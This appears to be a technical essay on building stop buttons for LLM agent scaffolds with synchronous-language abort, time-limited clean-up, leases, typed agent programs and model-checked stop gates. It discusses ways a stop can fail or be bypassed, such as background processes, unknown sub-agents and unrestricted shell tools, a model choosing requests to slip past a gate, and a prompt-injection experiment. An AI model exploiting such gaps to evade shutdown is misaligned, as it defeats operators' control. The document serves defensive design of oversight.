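Esterel and Céu have a statement for releasing resources. Sant’Anna, Ierusalimschy and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of the Synchronous Language CÉU* that a `finalize` clause attaches clean-up code to a block, which runs even if an abort ends the block early. In one of their examples, a program sends a message from memory that belongs to the block, then waits for an acknowledgement. If an abort ends the block before the acknowledgement arrives, the transmission may still be reading memory the program has released, so the finalizer cancels the transmission.

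HipHop.js makes its kill clause optional, but the Céu compiler rejects this program if the finalizer is missing. It looks for calls to outside code that pass or return a pointer, a memory address that stands for a resource. According to Sant'Anna and colleagues, the compiler can't check whether the finalizer handles the resource properly. The rule also covers only pointers, not the other effects of a call. It might make the programmer deal with the memory that holds a payment request, but that wouldn't return the money.

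A finalizer runs in the same reaction that aborts its block, so it has to be as quick as any other code in an instant. Closing a file is usually quick enough, but requesting a refund from a bank takes too long and has to run as an external task after the abort.

Database designers use sagas for longer repairs. A saga divides a job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the job fails or someone stops it, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. A saga for moving a database table could look like this:

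| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the table to its new location | Delete the copy |
| 2 | Switch the applications to the copy | Switch them back |
| 3 | Delete the old table | None |

If the stop comes after step 2, the program switches the applications back to the old table and then deletes the copy. Deleting the old table is the last step because it has no compensating action. This order prevents a stop between two steps from losing the whole table, which could happen if an agent deleted the old table first. Compensation is still not a perfect undo, because any new records the applications have written to the copy are lost with it unless the program transfers them first.

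Abort discards the body's state, so the list of steps has to be stored outside the body. The list can also be incomplete. If the body records a payment only when the bank confirms it, and the confirmation arrives in the same instant as STOP, a strong abort stops the body from recording the payment, and the clean-up doesn't refund it. The scaffold should record each step before starting it, and the clean-up should check with the bank whether the payment went through.

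### Clean-up with a time limit

A refund is itself an action, so an operator can't have both a refund and a guarantee that the scaffold takes no further action after a stop. A weaker guarantee is possible. After a stop, the scaffold starts only actions from a list that the programmer wrote in advance, and only for a limited time:

```
abort
  run AGENT_LOOP
when immediate STOP do
  abort
    run CLEAN_UP
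  when 30 SECOND do
    emit UNFINISHED
  end abort
end abort
```

The clean-up is outside the agent's body, so aborting the agent doesn't end the clean-up. If the clean-up takes longer than 30 seconds, the program ends it and emits UNFINISHED, the signal for the operator to check the list of steps by hand. Another abort around the whole program, with its own FORCE button, would let the operator skip the clean-up.

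Without a time limit on CLEAN_UP, the stop could replace one endless computation with another. CLEAN_UP should also be ordinary code that makes no model calls, because otherwise the model's output would determine which actions follow the stop.

Shutdown code is also easy to get wrong. *Deterministic Reactive Programming for Cyber-physical Systems* (Menard, 2024) cites a study by Hedden and Zhao of 12 production systems built from actors, which are concurrent objects that exchange messages. Faulty coordination at shutdown caused 4.8% of the reported bugs, twice the share for startup. The figures cover only known bugs, and agent scaffolds may differ, but this is still a good reason to test the clean-up as thoroughly as the agent's normal work.

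### Stop categories for machines

Builders of industrial machines face the same choice between an immediate stop and an orderly one. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms. The last column of this table adds the closest equivalent in a scaffold.

| Category | Machine | Scaffold |
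|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Strong abort, and forced termination of all tools |
| 1 | Stops in an orderly way, then loses power | Abort, clean-up with a time limit, then forced termination |
| 2 | Stops but keeps its power | Suspension |

In a category 1 stop, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the machine keeps its power in order to stop. Weak abort gives the agent one extra instant, which may resemble a category 1 stop but is too short for most repairs, and the agent's own code determines what happens in it.

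Schneider Electric says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment. The same approach suits agents. A category 0 stop is fine for an agent that only reads web pages, but an agent that moves database tables needs category 1.

Emergency stops have stricter rules. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL cites the standard's requirement that an emergency stop be category 0 or 1 and override all other functions in all modes. By this rule, a pause button is not an emergency stop, and neither is an abort inside a suspension, because that abort doesn't work while the agent is suspended.

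A category 0 stop removes the energy a machine needs to move, whereas a kill signal may be only a request. The closest equivalent in software is to take away what a tool needs to act, such as its process, network connection or passwords.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. The rule applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details depend on the system and its risks.

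The wording is closer to category 1 than to category 0. A strong abort halts the system but does not make the resulting state safe. There is still little guidance on what counts as safe. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the rule as requiring a deactivation mechanism, a deactivation procedure, or both, but does not define a safe state. One of the guide's recurring examples is a smart insulin pump. A pump that simply stops could leave a patient without insulin, so a safe halt might mean a fixed dose and an alarm.

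Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as those in Annex I. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Article 14 is in Section 2.

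One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The standardisation bodies were still working on the rest, including a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight that might eventually cover stop functions in more detail.

### Actions that bypass the scaffold

The claim's first premise was that every action passes through the scaffold. This is true if the agent's only tools are fixed operations such as "read this file" or "send this email", but not if a tool can run arbitrary code.

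Suppose a coding agent runs a script to test a website. The script starts a web server in the background, runs the tests and exits. The scaffold receives DONE and treats the tool as finished, but the server is still running. If the operator then presses stop, the scaffold issues no kill signal for the server because it has no record of that process. Many ordinary scripts leave processes running in this way.

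The tool gate from the earlier example can allow or refuse the script, but it doesn't control the individual actions inside it. The designer therefore has to make Premise 1 true by ensuring that code the agent writes or runs can affect the outside world only through channels the scaffold can close.

One approach is for the operating system to keep everything that a tool starts in one closed environment and end it all together, including processes that the scaffold has no record of. Another is to restrict what the agent's code can express.

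*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes the second approach. In its system, ELBA, the model acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language in which every expression has a type. The type specifies what kind of value the expression produces, such as a number or text, and which effects it may have on the outside world. A program that should return a number and have no effects can't delete a file, because the type of the deletion doesn't match.

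Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from the DBLP database. The developer defines an effect type with three operations, which search the database, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. The append operation accepts only values marked as trusted, and only the fetch operation can produce them. The model can combine the three operations with any computation that has no effects, such as sorting entries by year. A program that tries to write to the file directly fails the type check and never runs. The model then receives the error message and tries again.

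A generated program can also call the model again with its intermediate results, which gives ELBA the usual agent loop. The parent program's type limits these sub-agents too, so a parent can give a sub-agent fewer permissions than it has, but never more.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this works in general. A trace is the sequence of tool calls with observable side effects in a run. If a language guarantees some property of every well-typed program's traces, the guarantee still holds after the language gains a function that calls a model. The proof replaces each model call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the returned program, and runs it only if the check succeeds. This function is a well-typed program, so the original guarantee covers it. Nested calls follow by induction on their depth. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the result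 doesn't depend on how capable or well-behaved the model is.

They also tested ELBA on simulated office-chat tasks in which some of the data contained an attacker's instructions. All four models resisted the ordinary attacks even without a policy. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by making the sub-agents follow the attacker's instructions directly. Each model went through 735 such runs:

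| Setting | Attacks resisted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without a policy | 425 to 621 | 494 to 558 |
| With a policy | 735 | 294 to 351 |

The policy stopped every attack, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks by a third or more. Much of this reduction may come from the policy's specific restrictions on what an agent may do after it has read untrusted data. A policy that only required every action to go through the scaffold would forbid less, so agents might complete more tasks under it, but the experiment doesn't test that.

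### A stop check that the agent's code cannot skip

Zhou and colleagues study what an agent may access, but their theorem also suggests a way to stop it. Suppose each permitted operation only sends a request to the synchronous scaffold and waits for the result. Since a well-typed program has no other way to affect the world, all its actions pass through the scaffold, and a strong abort around the code that accepts requests blocks every new one. The agent's program might continue to compute after the stop, but its results would have no effect.

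This is better than ordinary cooperative cancellation because the check is in the operations themselves, so the agent's code can't act without it.

The type check covers the programs the model writes but not what the permitted operations do internally, so an operation that can run any shell command would reopen the gap. Many coding agents rely on such an operation to use existing compilers and test programs, which are not written in ELBA's restricted Haskell. These tools still need to run in a closed environment, and Zhou and colleagues describe their method as complementary to such environments.

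ELBA's types also don't limit how long a program runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer type systems could add guarantees about termination and resource use. Without such guarantees, a generated program has to run as an external task that the operating system can kill.

### Stopping an agent on several machines

A large agent may run its sub-agents on different computers. In a common design for such systems, called globally asynchronous, locally synchronous, each machine runs its own synchronous program with its own instants. STOP is present for the whole program at once within a machine, but it travels between machines as an ordinary message, which takes a varying amount of time to arrive.

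The stop should go directly to every machine. Suppose a message takes up to 100 milliseconds, and each machine needs up to 4 milliseconds to finish its current instant and react. A direct message then stops new actions everywhere within 104 milliseconds. If each machine instead passes the stop on to the sub-agents it started, a machine three steps down the tree may take up to 312 milliseconds to stop.

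Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Lohstroh points out that two observers may see distant events in different orders, and that there is no physically "true" order. *Reactors* gives the example of an aircraft door that receives one message to disarm its emergency slide and another to open. If the door opens before the slide is disarmed, the slide can deploy by accident.

Lohstroh's solution gives each message a timestamp and makes every machine process messages in timestamp order. Before a machine acts on a message with timestamp *g*, it waits until its own clock shows

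*g* + *D* + *L* + *E*

*D* is the longest time the sender takes to send a message, *L* is the longest network delay, and *E* is the largest difference between two machines' clocks. Once a machine's clock is *D* + *L* + *E* past a given timestamp, every message with an earlier timestamp must have arrived. In an example with a database on two machines, the three limits add up to 30 milliseconds.

Under this rule, a sub-agent would wait 30 milliseconds before each action. If the operator pressed stop before the action's timestamp, the stop would arrive during the wait and cancel the action. The delay is tiny compared with a model call, and it ensures that every machine places the stop at the same point in the sequence of actions.

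But the rule works only if its three limits hold. If a message arrives too late, the receiving machine can detect this from the timestamp, but it may already have acted. If the connection fails completely, the stop never arrives, and the machine carries on after its 30-millisecond wait because the rule allows it to proceed when it has received no message.

Lohstroh also describes a centralised alternative in which each machine must consult a coordinator before it advances its logical time. If the coordinator or the connection fails, the machine can't continue. Lohstroh lists two disadvantages of the coordinator, that it is a single point of failure and that it can slow the whole system down. For an emergency stop, however, halting after a failure is safer.

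### Permission that expires

A lease is a less demanding version of the same idea. It is a permission to act that expires after a short time unless the coordinator renews it. Each machine could run this program:

```
  abort
    run AGENT_LOOP
  when immediate [STOP or EXPIRED]
||
  loop
    await 5 SECOND;
    emit EXPIRED
  each RENEW
```

The lower branch restarts its count whenever RENEW is present. If five seconds pass without a renewal, it emits EXPIRED, which ends the agent just as STOP would. SECOND comes from the machine's own clock, so the agent can't delay the expiry.

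Each machine requests a renewal every second, and the surrounding software discards any answer that takes longer than one second. After a stop, the coordinator grants no more renewals. The last valid answer can arrive at most one second after the stop, and the lease ends at most five seconds later. Every agent, even a disconnected one, therefore ends within about six seconds, plus the time for a reaction. This limit requires only that each machine's clock run at roughly the right speed and that its program keep reacting. It doesn't depend on synchronised clocks or a maximum network delay.

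Leases also cover machines that the operator doesn't know about. If a sub-agent opens another sub-agent on a new machine while the stop is still on its way, the new machine isn't on the list of recipients and never receives STOP. But its lease, like all the others, expires unless the coordinator renews it.

A short lease stops agents quickly but makes them sensitive to brief network failures. With the program above, a six-second outage would end hours of work. The scaffold could instead suspend the agent when the lease expires, resume it after a renewal, and abort it only if the outage lasts for, say, ten minutes. The abort and its timer belong outside the suspension, as with any hold.

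Services outside the scaffold can apply the same principle. If a payment service accepts only passwords that expire after a minute, and only the coordinator can issue new ones, a background process that the scaffold has no record of may keep running, but it will soon be unable to spend money.

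## Determinism with a language model inside

Synchronous programs are deterministic, so the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same outputs. A language model may reply differently to the same text, but a synchronous program that uses one stays deterministic because the model's reply is one of the program's inputs. The guarantee of abort would hold even if the program were not deterministic.

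### Replies and their timing as inputs

Lohstroh (2021) calls a model of a system deterministic if the initial state and the inputs define exactly one behaviour. A synchronous program meets this definition because each reaction is a function of the current state and inputs, so the initial state and the sequence of inputs determine the whole run.

In a scaffold, the inputs of an instant are everything that arrives from outside: button presses, clock ticks, tool results and model replies. The instant in which a reply arrives is also part of the input. Suppose a scaffold asks three models the same question and uses the first answer. The same three replies can lead to different actions on Monday and Tuesday if they arrive in a different order. The program is still deterministic, because its inputs differed.

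The program is no longer deterministic in this sense if it reads something that is not among its recorded inputs. A host function that draws a random number or looks up the time would do this, so a programmer who wants determinism has to pass such values in as inputs.

### Why abort does not need a deterministic model

Under a strong abort, the body doesn't run in any instant in which the stop signal is present. Earlier replies can affect the body's state at that point, but the rule is the same for every state. The agent therefore ends at the first STOP after the abort has started, whatever the earlier replies were. This also holds if the body makes random choices, since the abort never uses their results. The argument follows from the definition of abort, not from a published result about agents.

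Determinism also does not imply that a program can be stopped. The repaired BUSY program, which tests `pre(BUSY)` in its stop condition, is deterministic and never stops.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most formal languages for coordinating processes assume the processes are deterministic. It argues that specifications in these languages hold only "in expectation" when the processes are language models. This is right for a property such as "the reviewer approves the plan within three rounds", which depends on what the models write. The guarantee of abort doesn't depend on what they write, so it holds in every run.

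### Replay, tests and faults

Determinism is still useful, mainly for diagnosing failures. *Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines* (Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of timestamped inputs as a test with exactly one correct response, which the program defines. A scaffold that logs its inputs at each instant can replay a whole run without calling the model or any tool.

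This makes the stop button quick to test. Suppose a recorded run has 800 instants, half of them with a model reply. A tester can replay it 800 times, each time with STOP in a different instant, and check that the program starts nothing from then on. At 2 milliseconds per reaction, this takes about 11 minutes. With a live model that takes 10 seconds per reply, the same tests would need more than 18 days. But the tests cover only the recorded replies, so a claim about all possible replies needs a proof.

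A log is valid only until the replayed program sends the model something new. If the tester changes the prompt, the recorded reply is no longer the one the model would have given. Tests of STOP avoid this problem because a stopped agent needs no further replies. But when a test ends a hold with "yes, but use the other folder", the model receives new input, and the log has no valid reply to it.

Replay also helps identify which component was at fault. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the log shows whether the model issued the deletion request, whether the gate should have blocked it, and whether STOP arrived before or after the request. If the replay behaves differently from the original run, the program must have an input that the log doesn't contain.

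Timing makes tests harder to repeat, because a model's speed depends on the server. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office workers in a simulated organisation, counts each model turn as 30 simulated seconds by default, however long the turn really takes. This allows replay but makes the benchmark insensitive to real delays. Those delays can have a large effect. In Gaia2, a benchmark in which the simulated world keeps moving while the model generates, removing the delay raised one model's score on time-sensitive scenarios from 0.0% to 34.4%. A scaffold in daily use can't control its delays, so it should log when each reply arrives.

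### Making inference repeatable

A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the server chooses among them. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token. Repeating a prompt at this setting often still produces different replies, though many users expect identical ones.

The same prompt can produce different replies because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the number format most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and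 still give a user different results, because the user's request lands in a different batch each time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the numbers can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced the server's tokens per second by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output slows down every other request in its batch, with a loss of 56% in one test. Its method generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes any part that differs from the reference result, so most of the slowdown falls on the requests that need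 repeatable output.

*BlockLock* (November 2026) instead fixes the batch size and the shape of the computation for each installation, so its guarantee doesn't extend to other batch sizes. It also describes CoRun, which ties the random numbers to the request so that replies are repeatable even at temperatures above zero. More precise arithmetic is another option. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit numbers removed most of the variation that appeared with the 16-bit formats.

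A scaffold doesn't need repeatable inference to stop. Repeatable inference is useful when a log has no recorded reply to replay, because a tester can change one line of the prompt and attribute any difference in the reply to that line. This requires control over the server and the model version, which users of commercial models rarely have. Repeatable inference also fixes only the text of a reply, not when it arrives.

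*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether and argues that variation is essential to how language models work. Some variation is also useful for testing, because a model that always gives the same reply exercises only one path through the scaffold.

### Lingua Franca

Lingua Franca, the coordination language whose modes were the earlier example of resuming and restarting, descends from the synchronous languages. Its components are called reactors. According to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026), the programmer decides in advance each reactor's input and output ports, state variables and possible reactions. A reaction is ordinary code, for example in Python or C, that runs when an event arrives.

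Every event has a tag, which is essentially a timestamp in logical time. The program handles events in the order of their tags, and a port has at most one event per tag, much like a signal in Esterel. If one event triggers several reactions in the same reactor, they run in the order the programmer wrote them. As in Esterel, the compiler rejects programs in which a reaction depends on itself within one tag.

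Events from outside enter a Lingua Franca program through a physical action. When an event arrives, the runtime tags it with the current time on the computer's clock. Lohstroh and colleagues explain that from then on, only the tag determines when the program handles the event. The log of a run is a list of events with their tags, which puts the idea of replies as inputs into practice.

Physical actions can also limit floods of input, such as the 1,000 tokens per second from 20 sub-agents in the earlier example. The programmer can set a minimum spacing between events and choose whether the runtime drops an event that comes too soon, delays it or uses it to replace an earlier one. A stop button needs its own physical action, or the runtime might drop a STOP that arrives just after a token.

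Unlike Esterel, Lingua Franca treats physical time explicitly. A reaction can have a deadline, which limits how far physical time may run ahead of the event's tag before the reaction starts. If the reaction is late, the runtime executes separate code, the deadline handler, instead. Whether a deadline is met depends on the machine's speed, so Lohstroh and colleagues describe the program as deterministic only as long as no deadline is violated. They regard the handlers as a way to handle faults.

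### The agentic driving coach

*Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) uses Lingua Franca to build a program that contains a language model and has to respond in time. The model coaches a learner driver and can brake in an emergency. The driver, the car and the road are simulated, and the driver follows a fixed script.

The program has four reactors:

- Driver perceives the surroundings every 100 milliseconds and operates the pedals and steering wheel. A delay of 500 milliseconds represents human reaction time.
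- Car computes the speed from the driver's actions and the coach's commands.
- Environment computes the distance travelled.
- Coach contains two smaller reactors, one that calls the model and a planner that acts on the reply.

The model replies with a control signal and one sentence of advice, in at most 30 tokens. The signal (NONE, WARNING or ACTUATE) puts the planner into one of three modes. In monitoring mode, the planner doesn't intervene. In warning mode, it passes on the advice, at most once per second. In actuation mode, it sends the car a command, which takes effect after 200 milliseconds.

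Prahlad and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on a single workstation. They ran each model 300 times and set its deadline to the longest time they measured. In the main test, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop at a sign 100 metres ahead.

| Model | Deadline | Result at the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | Wrong instructions, and the car doesn't stop |
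| 8 billion parameters | 250 ms | The car stops, with more instructions and commands |
| 70 billion parameters | 613 ms | The car stops closer to the sign, with fewer instructions and commands |

The fastest model was therefore useless, and the slowest was the best. The results were similar when the car had to slow from 18 to 11 metres per second or change lanes, and the smallest model was unsafe in both cases.

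The program calls the model every 100 milliseconds, and some calls missed their deadlines, most often in the lane change. Prahlad and colleagues consider the misses relatively rare and attribute them to the program's overhead, the frequent calls, and slower replies when the driving situation changes quickly. Frequent calls matter because, under Lingua Franca's rules, delays can accumulate. If every call took 250 milliseconds and the program made them one after another, the second would start 150 milliseconds late and the third 300 milliseconds late, so the third would miss a 250-millisecond deadline before it began.

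Given the same driver behaviour, replies and reply times, the program always behaved the same way, including which deadlines it missed. The study thus confirms that a program can be deterministic even if the language model it calls isn't. But one of the study's explanations for the missed deadlines is the program's own overhead, which isn't one of those inputs. Replaying a run exactly would also require a record of when each reaction started.

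### Whether a late model call is preempted

The driving coach doesn't preempt a late call. As Edward Lee and two co-authors explain in *Working with Deadlines* (2025), a deadline in Lingua Franca limits only when a reaction starts. Once the reaction is running, the deadline has no further effect by itself.

The coach therefore also uses `lf_check_deadline()`, which checks whether a running reaction's deadline has passed and can run the handler. Cancellation is cooperative, because the reaction's own code must call the function. The function can also fail without the programmer noticing. *Fix for the wrong return value of lf_check_deadline*, by byeonggiljun (April 2026), corrected a bug that made it report no violation after a missed deadline if the caller had asked it not to run the handler.

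In the code that Prahlad and colleagues print, the model call is a single Python statement that waits for the complete reply. The reaction can check the time before or after this statement but not during it. If the reply takes two seconds, the emergency fallback starts only after a car at 10 metres per second has travelled 20 metres. If the call hangs, the fallback never starts. The rest of the program also waits, because it must finish all reactions with one tag before moving on to the next, so a hung call creates the endless instant that the third premise has to rule out.

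In an example program by Asch and Lee, every fourth event arrives late, and the deadline handler runs only after the late event arrives. As a partial remedy, they add a watchdog, a timer that runs its own code if an event is more than 250 milliseconds late. In the coach, a watchdog in a separate reactor could apply the brakes in time, although the model call would continue. An abort around Esterel's `exec` would go further by issuing a kill signal and ending the program's wait for the reply.

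### A quiz game, and the nearest other systems

*LLM Demo Overview* (Prahlad and Kim, 2025) describes a smaller Lingua Franca program, a quiz game that keeps its model calls outside the reactions. Two models answer the same question, and a judge announces whichever answer arrives first. Each call runs in a separate thread, and the reply enters the program as a physical action. If no answer arrives within 60 seconds, the judge reports a timeout.

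The program's code never cancels a call, so a late answer to one question can be announced as the answer to the next. Suppose model B answers the first question, and the user types a second one while model A is still working on the first. Model A's reactor ignores the second question because it is busy. If A's answer to the first question then arrives before B's answer to the second, the judge announces it as the answer to the second. The first question's timer isn't cancelled either. If the user asks the second question 50 seconds after the first, that timer ends the wait for the second after only 10 seconds.

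Both errors are deterministic, so a tester who replays the inputs will reproduce them every time. An abort around each question would remove the old timer, and giving each call a unique number would let the program discard the old answer.

No published system appears to run an LLM agent's scaffold in a language with Esterel's strong abort. The driving coach and the quiz game come closest. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) treats agents as state machines that move in discrete time steps, but its language only describes the text the model receives at each step and does not run the agent. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) does run agents, and guarantees that they are never all waiting for each other. It leaves model calls that never return, and the timeouts they require, to future work.

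### Where the comparison with embedded control fails

Synchronous languages have worked well for controlling aircraft and other machines, which engineers understand much better than they understand language models.

An engineer can calculate an upper limit for the running time of a compiled reaction, but the longest of 300 measured model calls is not an upper limit. If later calls take place under the same conditions, the chance that the next one takes longer than all 300 is 1 in 301. At ten calls per second, a call would exceed the measured maximum about once every 30 seconds. Commercial model servers add queueing and network delays that the user can't measure in advance. An engineer can set a timeout in the scaffold but can't guarantee that the reply will arrive before it expires.

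A language model also has far more possible outputs than a brake sensor, which reports a number within a known range. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible replies of 30 tokens. The driving coach reduces each reply to one of three signals, and a scaffold can similarly accept only a fixed list of tool calls. But the arguments of those calls, such as the text of an email, remain open-ended. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes how the meaning of messages between agents can also drift over many rounds without an obvious error at any single step.

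Embedded programs usually have a fixed structure, whereas a model may generate requests for new sub-agents at any time. In Esterel, a programmer could put 20 copies of the sub-agent module inside one abort and queue further jobs until a copy is free. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* describes a more flexible approach, in which a model can write a new workflow during the run and the system checks it before executing it with the same guarantees. Zhou and colleagues limit the depth of nested model calls. A call at depth *n* can produce a program whose own calls have a depth of at most *n* − 1, and a call at depth zero returns nothing. This limits the depth of the sub-agent tree but not the number of sub-agents at each level.

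A model's behaviour changes with its prompt, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. A car's brakes obey the same physics whatever the controller does, so engineers can measure them once and rely on the result. An agent's prompt changes with every tool result, which can change both the content and the length of the reply, so measurements made with one prompt may not hold for the next.

The coach also shows the danger of putting safety rules in a prompt. One rule tells the model to reply ACTUATE if the distance is at most 25 metres and the speed is above 2.5 metres per second. The smallest model did not reliably follow its instructions, although two comparisons in ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time. A scaffold should compute its limits in code and use the model only for what code cannot do.

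These differences affect everything that depends on predicting the model, including deadlines, test coverage and the choice of which tool calls to allow. They don't weaken the abort, because it requires no knowledge of the body.

### Probabilistic synchronous languages

Some synchronous languages can calculate with probabilities. The best known is ProbZelus, which Guillaume Baudart, Louis Mandel and colleagues presented in 2020. It extends Zelus, a descendant of Lustre. The programmer writes a probabilistic model of something the program can't observe directly, such as a robot's true position, and the program updates its estimate in each instant as new measurements arrive. Ordinary deterministic code runs alongside the model and can use the estimate to make decisions.

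A scaffold could use such an estimate to decide when to give up on a model call. Suppose 1% of calls hang forever, and 5% of the others take more than a minute. After a minute without a reply, the probability that the call has hung is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

If only 0.5% of the other calls take more than two minutes, the probability after two minutes is about 67%, and the scaffold might cancel the call and retry it. The same method could track how often a tool fails or how quickly an agent spends its budget.

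The estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities the programmer supplies. Delays and failure rates are fairly easy to measure, but nobody has a reliable formula for how likely a model is to produce a given text if it is trying to avoid being stopped, and ProbZelus could not provide one. Its estimates also usually rely on random samples, so replaying a run requires recording the random number generator's seed as another input.

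Like a monitor model's verdict, an estimate should therefore be able to trigger a stop but never prevent one, as in the condition `STOP or LIKELY_HUNG`.

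## Proving that the scaffold stops

A proof that the scaffold stops has to cover every reply a model could give, not just recorded ones. Abort provides this guarantee for the code inside it, but a scaffold can still lose a stop because of how its parts interact, as in the earlier example where an error and a STOP occurred in the same instant. Testers could easily miss such a case, but a model checker would find it because it examines every possible run of the program.

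### An observer for the stop property

*Synchronous program verification with Lustre/Lesar* (Raymond, 2008) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The stop property is a safety property because it requires that the scaffold never emit a tool call from the first stop onwards.

In a synchronous language, a programmer can state such a property as an observer, a small program that runs beside another and reports whether the property holds. The observer is in the same language as the program, so the programmer doesn't have to learn a separate logic. In Lustre, the observer for the stop property has two equations:

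```
node observer(stop, tool_call: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var stopped: bool;
let
  stopped = stop -> (stop or pre stopped);
  ok = not (stopped and tool_call);
tel
```

The arrow separates the value in the first instant from the values in all later ones. `stopped` therefore becomes true at the first stop and stays true, and `ok` is false if a tool call occurs in that instant or later.

The program under test is a gate that passes on the agent's requests until a stop arrives:

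```
node gate(stop, request: bool) returns (tool_call: bool);
var stopped: bool;
let
  stopped = stop -> (stop or pre stopped);
  tool_call = request and not stopped;
tel
```

A programmer might leave out the memory and write `tool_call = request and not stop`. This gate blocks requests only while someone is holding the button down. The table shows a run in which the observer detects the mistake.

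| Instant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | false | true | false | false |
| request | true | true | false | true |
| tool_call, correct gate | true | false | false | false |
| tool_call, faulty gate | true | false | false | true |
| ok, faulty gate | true | true | true | false |

### The proof

The gate and the observer each have their own `stopped` variable. Let *gₙ* be the gate's value in instant *n*, *oₙ* the observer's, and *sₙ* the value of `stop`. The proof first shows by induction that the two variables are always equal:

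1. In the first instant, *g*₁ = *s*₁ = *o*₁.
2. If *gₙ* = *oₙ*, then *gₙ*₊₁ = *sₙ*₊₁ ∨ *gₙ* = *sₙ*₊₁ ∨ *oₙ* = *oₙ*₊₁.

The observer sets `ok` to false only if *oₙ* and the tool call are both true. The tool call is *requestₙ* ∧ ¬*gₙ*, which equals *requestₙ* ∧ ¬*oₙ*. This can't be true when *oₙ* is true, so `ok` is true in every instant.

Model checkers for Lustre automate this kind of argument. The simplest ones use k-induction, which *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (Garoche and Pesin, 2026) describes in two steps. The checker shows that the property holds in the first *k* instants, and that whenever it holds for *k* consecutive instants, it also holds in the next.

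Plain k-induction fails on this small gate if the checker uses only `ok`. The second step must hold from every state in which `ok` is true, including states the program can never reach. In one such unreachable state, the observer's variable is true and the gate's is false. From there, `ok` stays true if the agent makes no request for *k* instants, and a request in the next instant makes it false. Increasing *k* doesn't help, because the agent can go without a request for any number of instants.

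The checker also needs the fact that the two variables are always equal. *PKind* (Kahsai and Tinelli, 2011) presents a checker that searches for such facts while the induction runs and adds them as it finds them. This made verification faster and let the checker prove considerably more properties.

### Every reply is an allowed input

The proof makes no assumption about `request`. Ordinary code outside the gate reads the model's reply and sets `request` to true or false, and the proof covers both values in every instant. With two true-or-false inputs, the proof covers all 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible input sequences in the first 100 instants alone.

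The proof covers the sequences of requests that a model would produce to try to get a call past the stop. A more capable model can choose its requests more cleverly, but the proof already covers every sequence it could choose. The result therefore also holds for future models, as long as their requests go through the gate.

A programmer can weaken this guarantee by adding assumptions. Lustre's `assert` statement restricts the inputs that a checker considers. Suppose someone asserts that the agent makes no requests after a stop, perhaps to remove an error message. The checker will then accept a gate that lets every request through. A reviewer should read the assertions as carefully as the property and reject any that restrict what the model may request.

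### Halting within a number of instants

The stop property doesn't require the scaffold to finish anything. An operator may also want its clean-up to end, which sounds like a liveness property. Raymond finds "eventually" too vague in practice and recommends a time limit, which turns the requirement into a safety property. An observer can count the instants since the stop:

```
since = if stopped then (0 -> pre since) + 1 else 0;
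ok = halted or since <= 30;
```

Here `ok` becomes false if the program has not halted by the 31st instant, counting the instant of the stop as the first.

Whether a checker can prove this depends on the meaning of `halted`. If it means that the scaffold's clean-up code has ended, and an abort with a counter limits the clean-up to 30 instants, the proof succeeds. If it means that every external task has ended, the checker finds a counterexample in which a tool never confirms. The programmer could assert that every tool confirms within 20 instants, but the proof would then only assume Premise 4. The limit is also counted in instants, so it limits the time in seconds only if instants keep coming.

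### The model checkers

A synchronous program is a state machine, and Raymond describes two ways to search its states for violations of a property. A forward search starts from the initial state and collects every state the program can reach. The property holds if none of these is an error state, meaning a state in which the property can fail. A backward search starts from the error states and collects every state that can lead to one of them. The property holds if the initial state is not in that collection.

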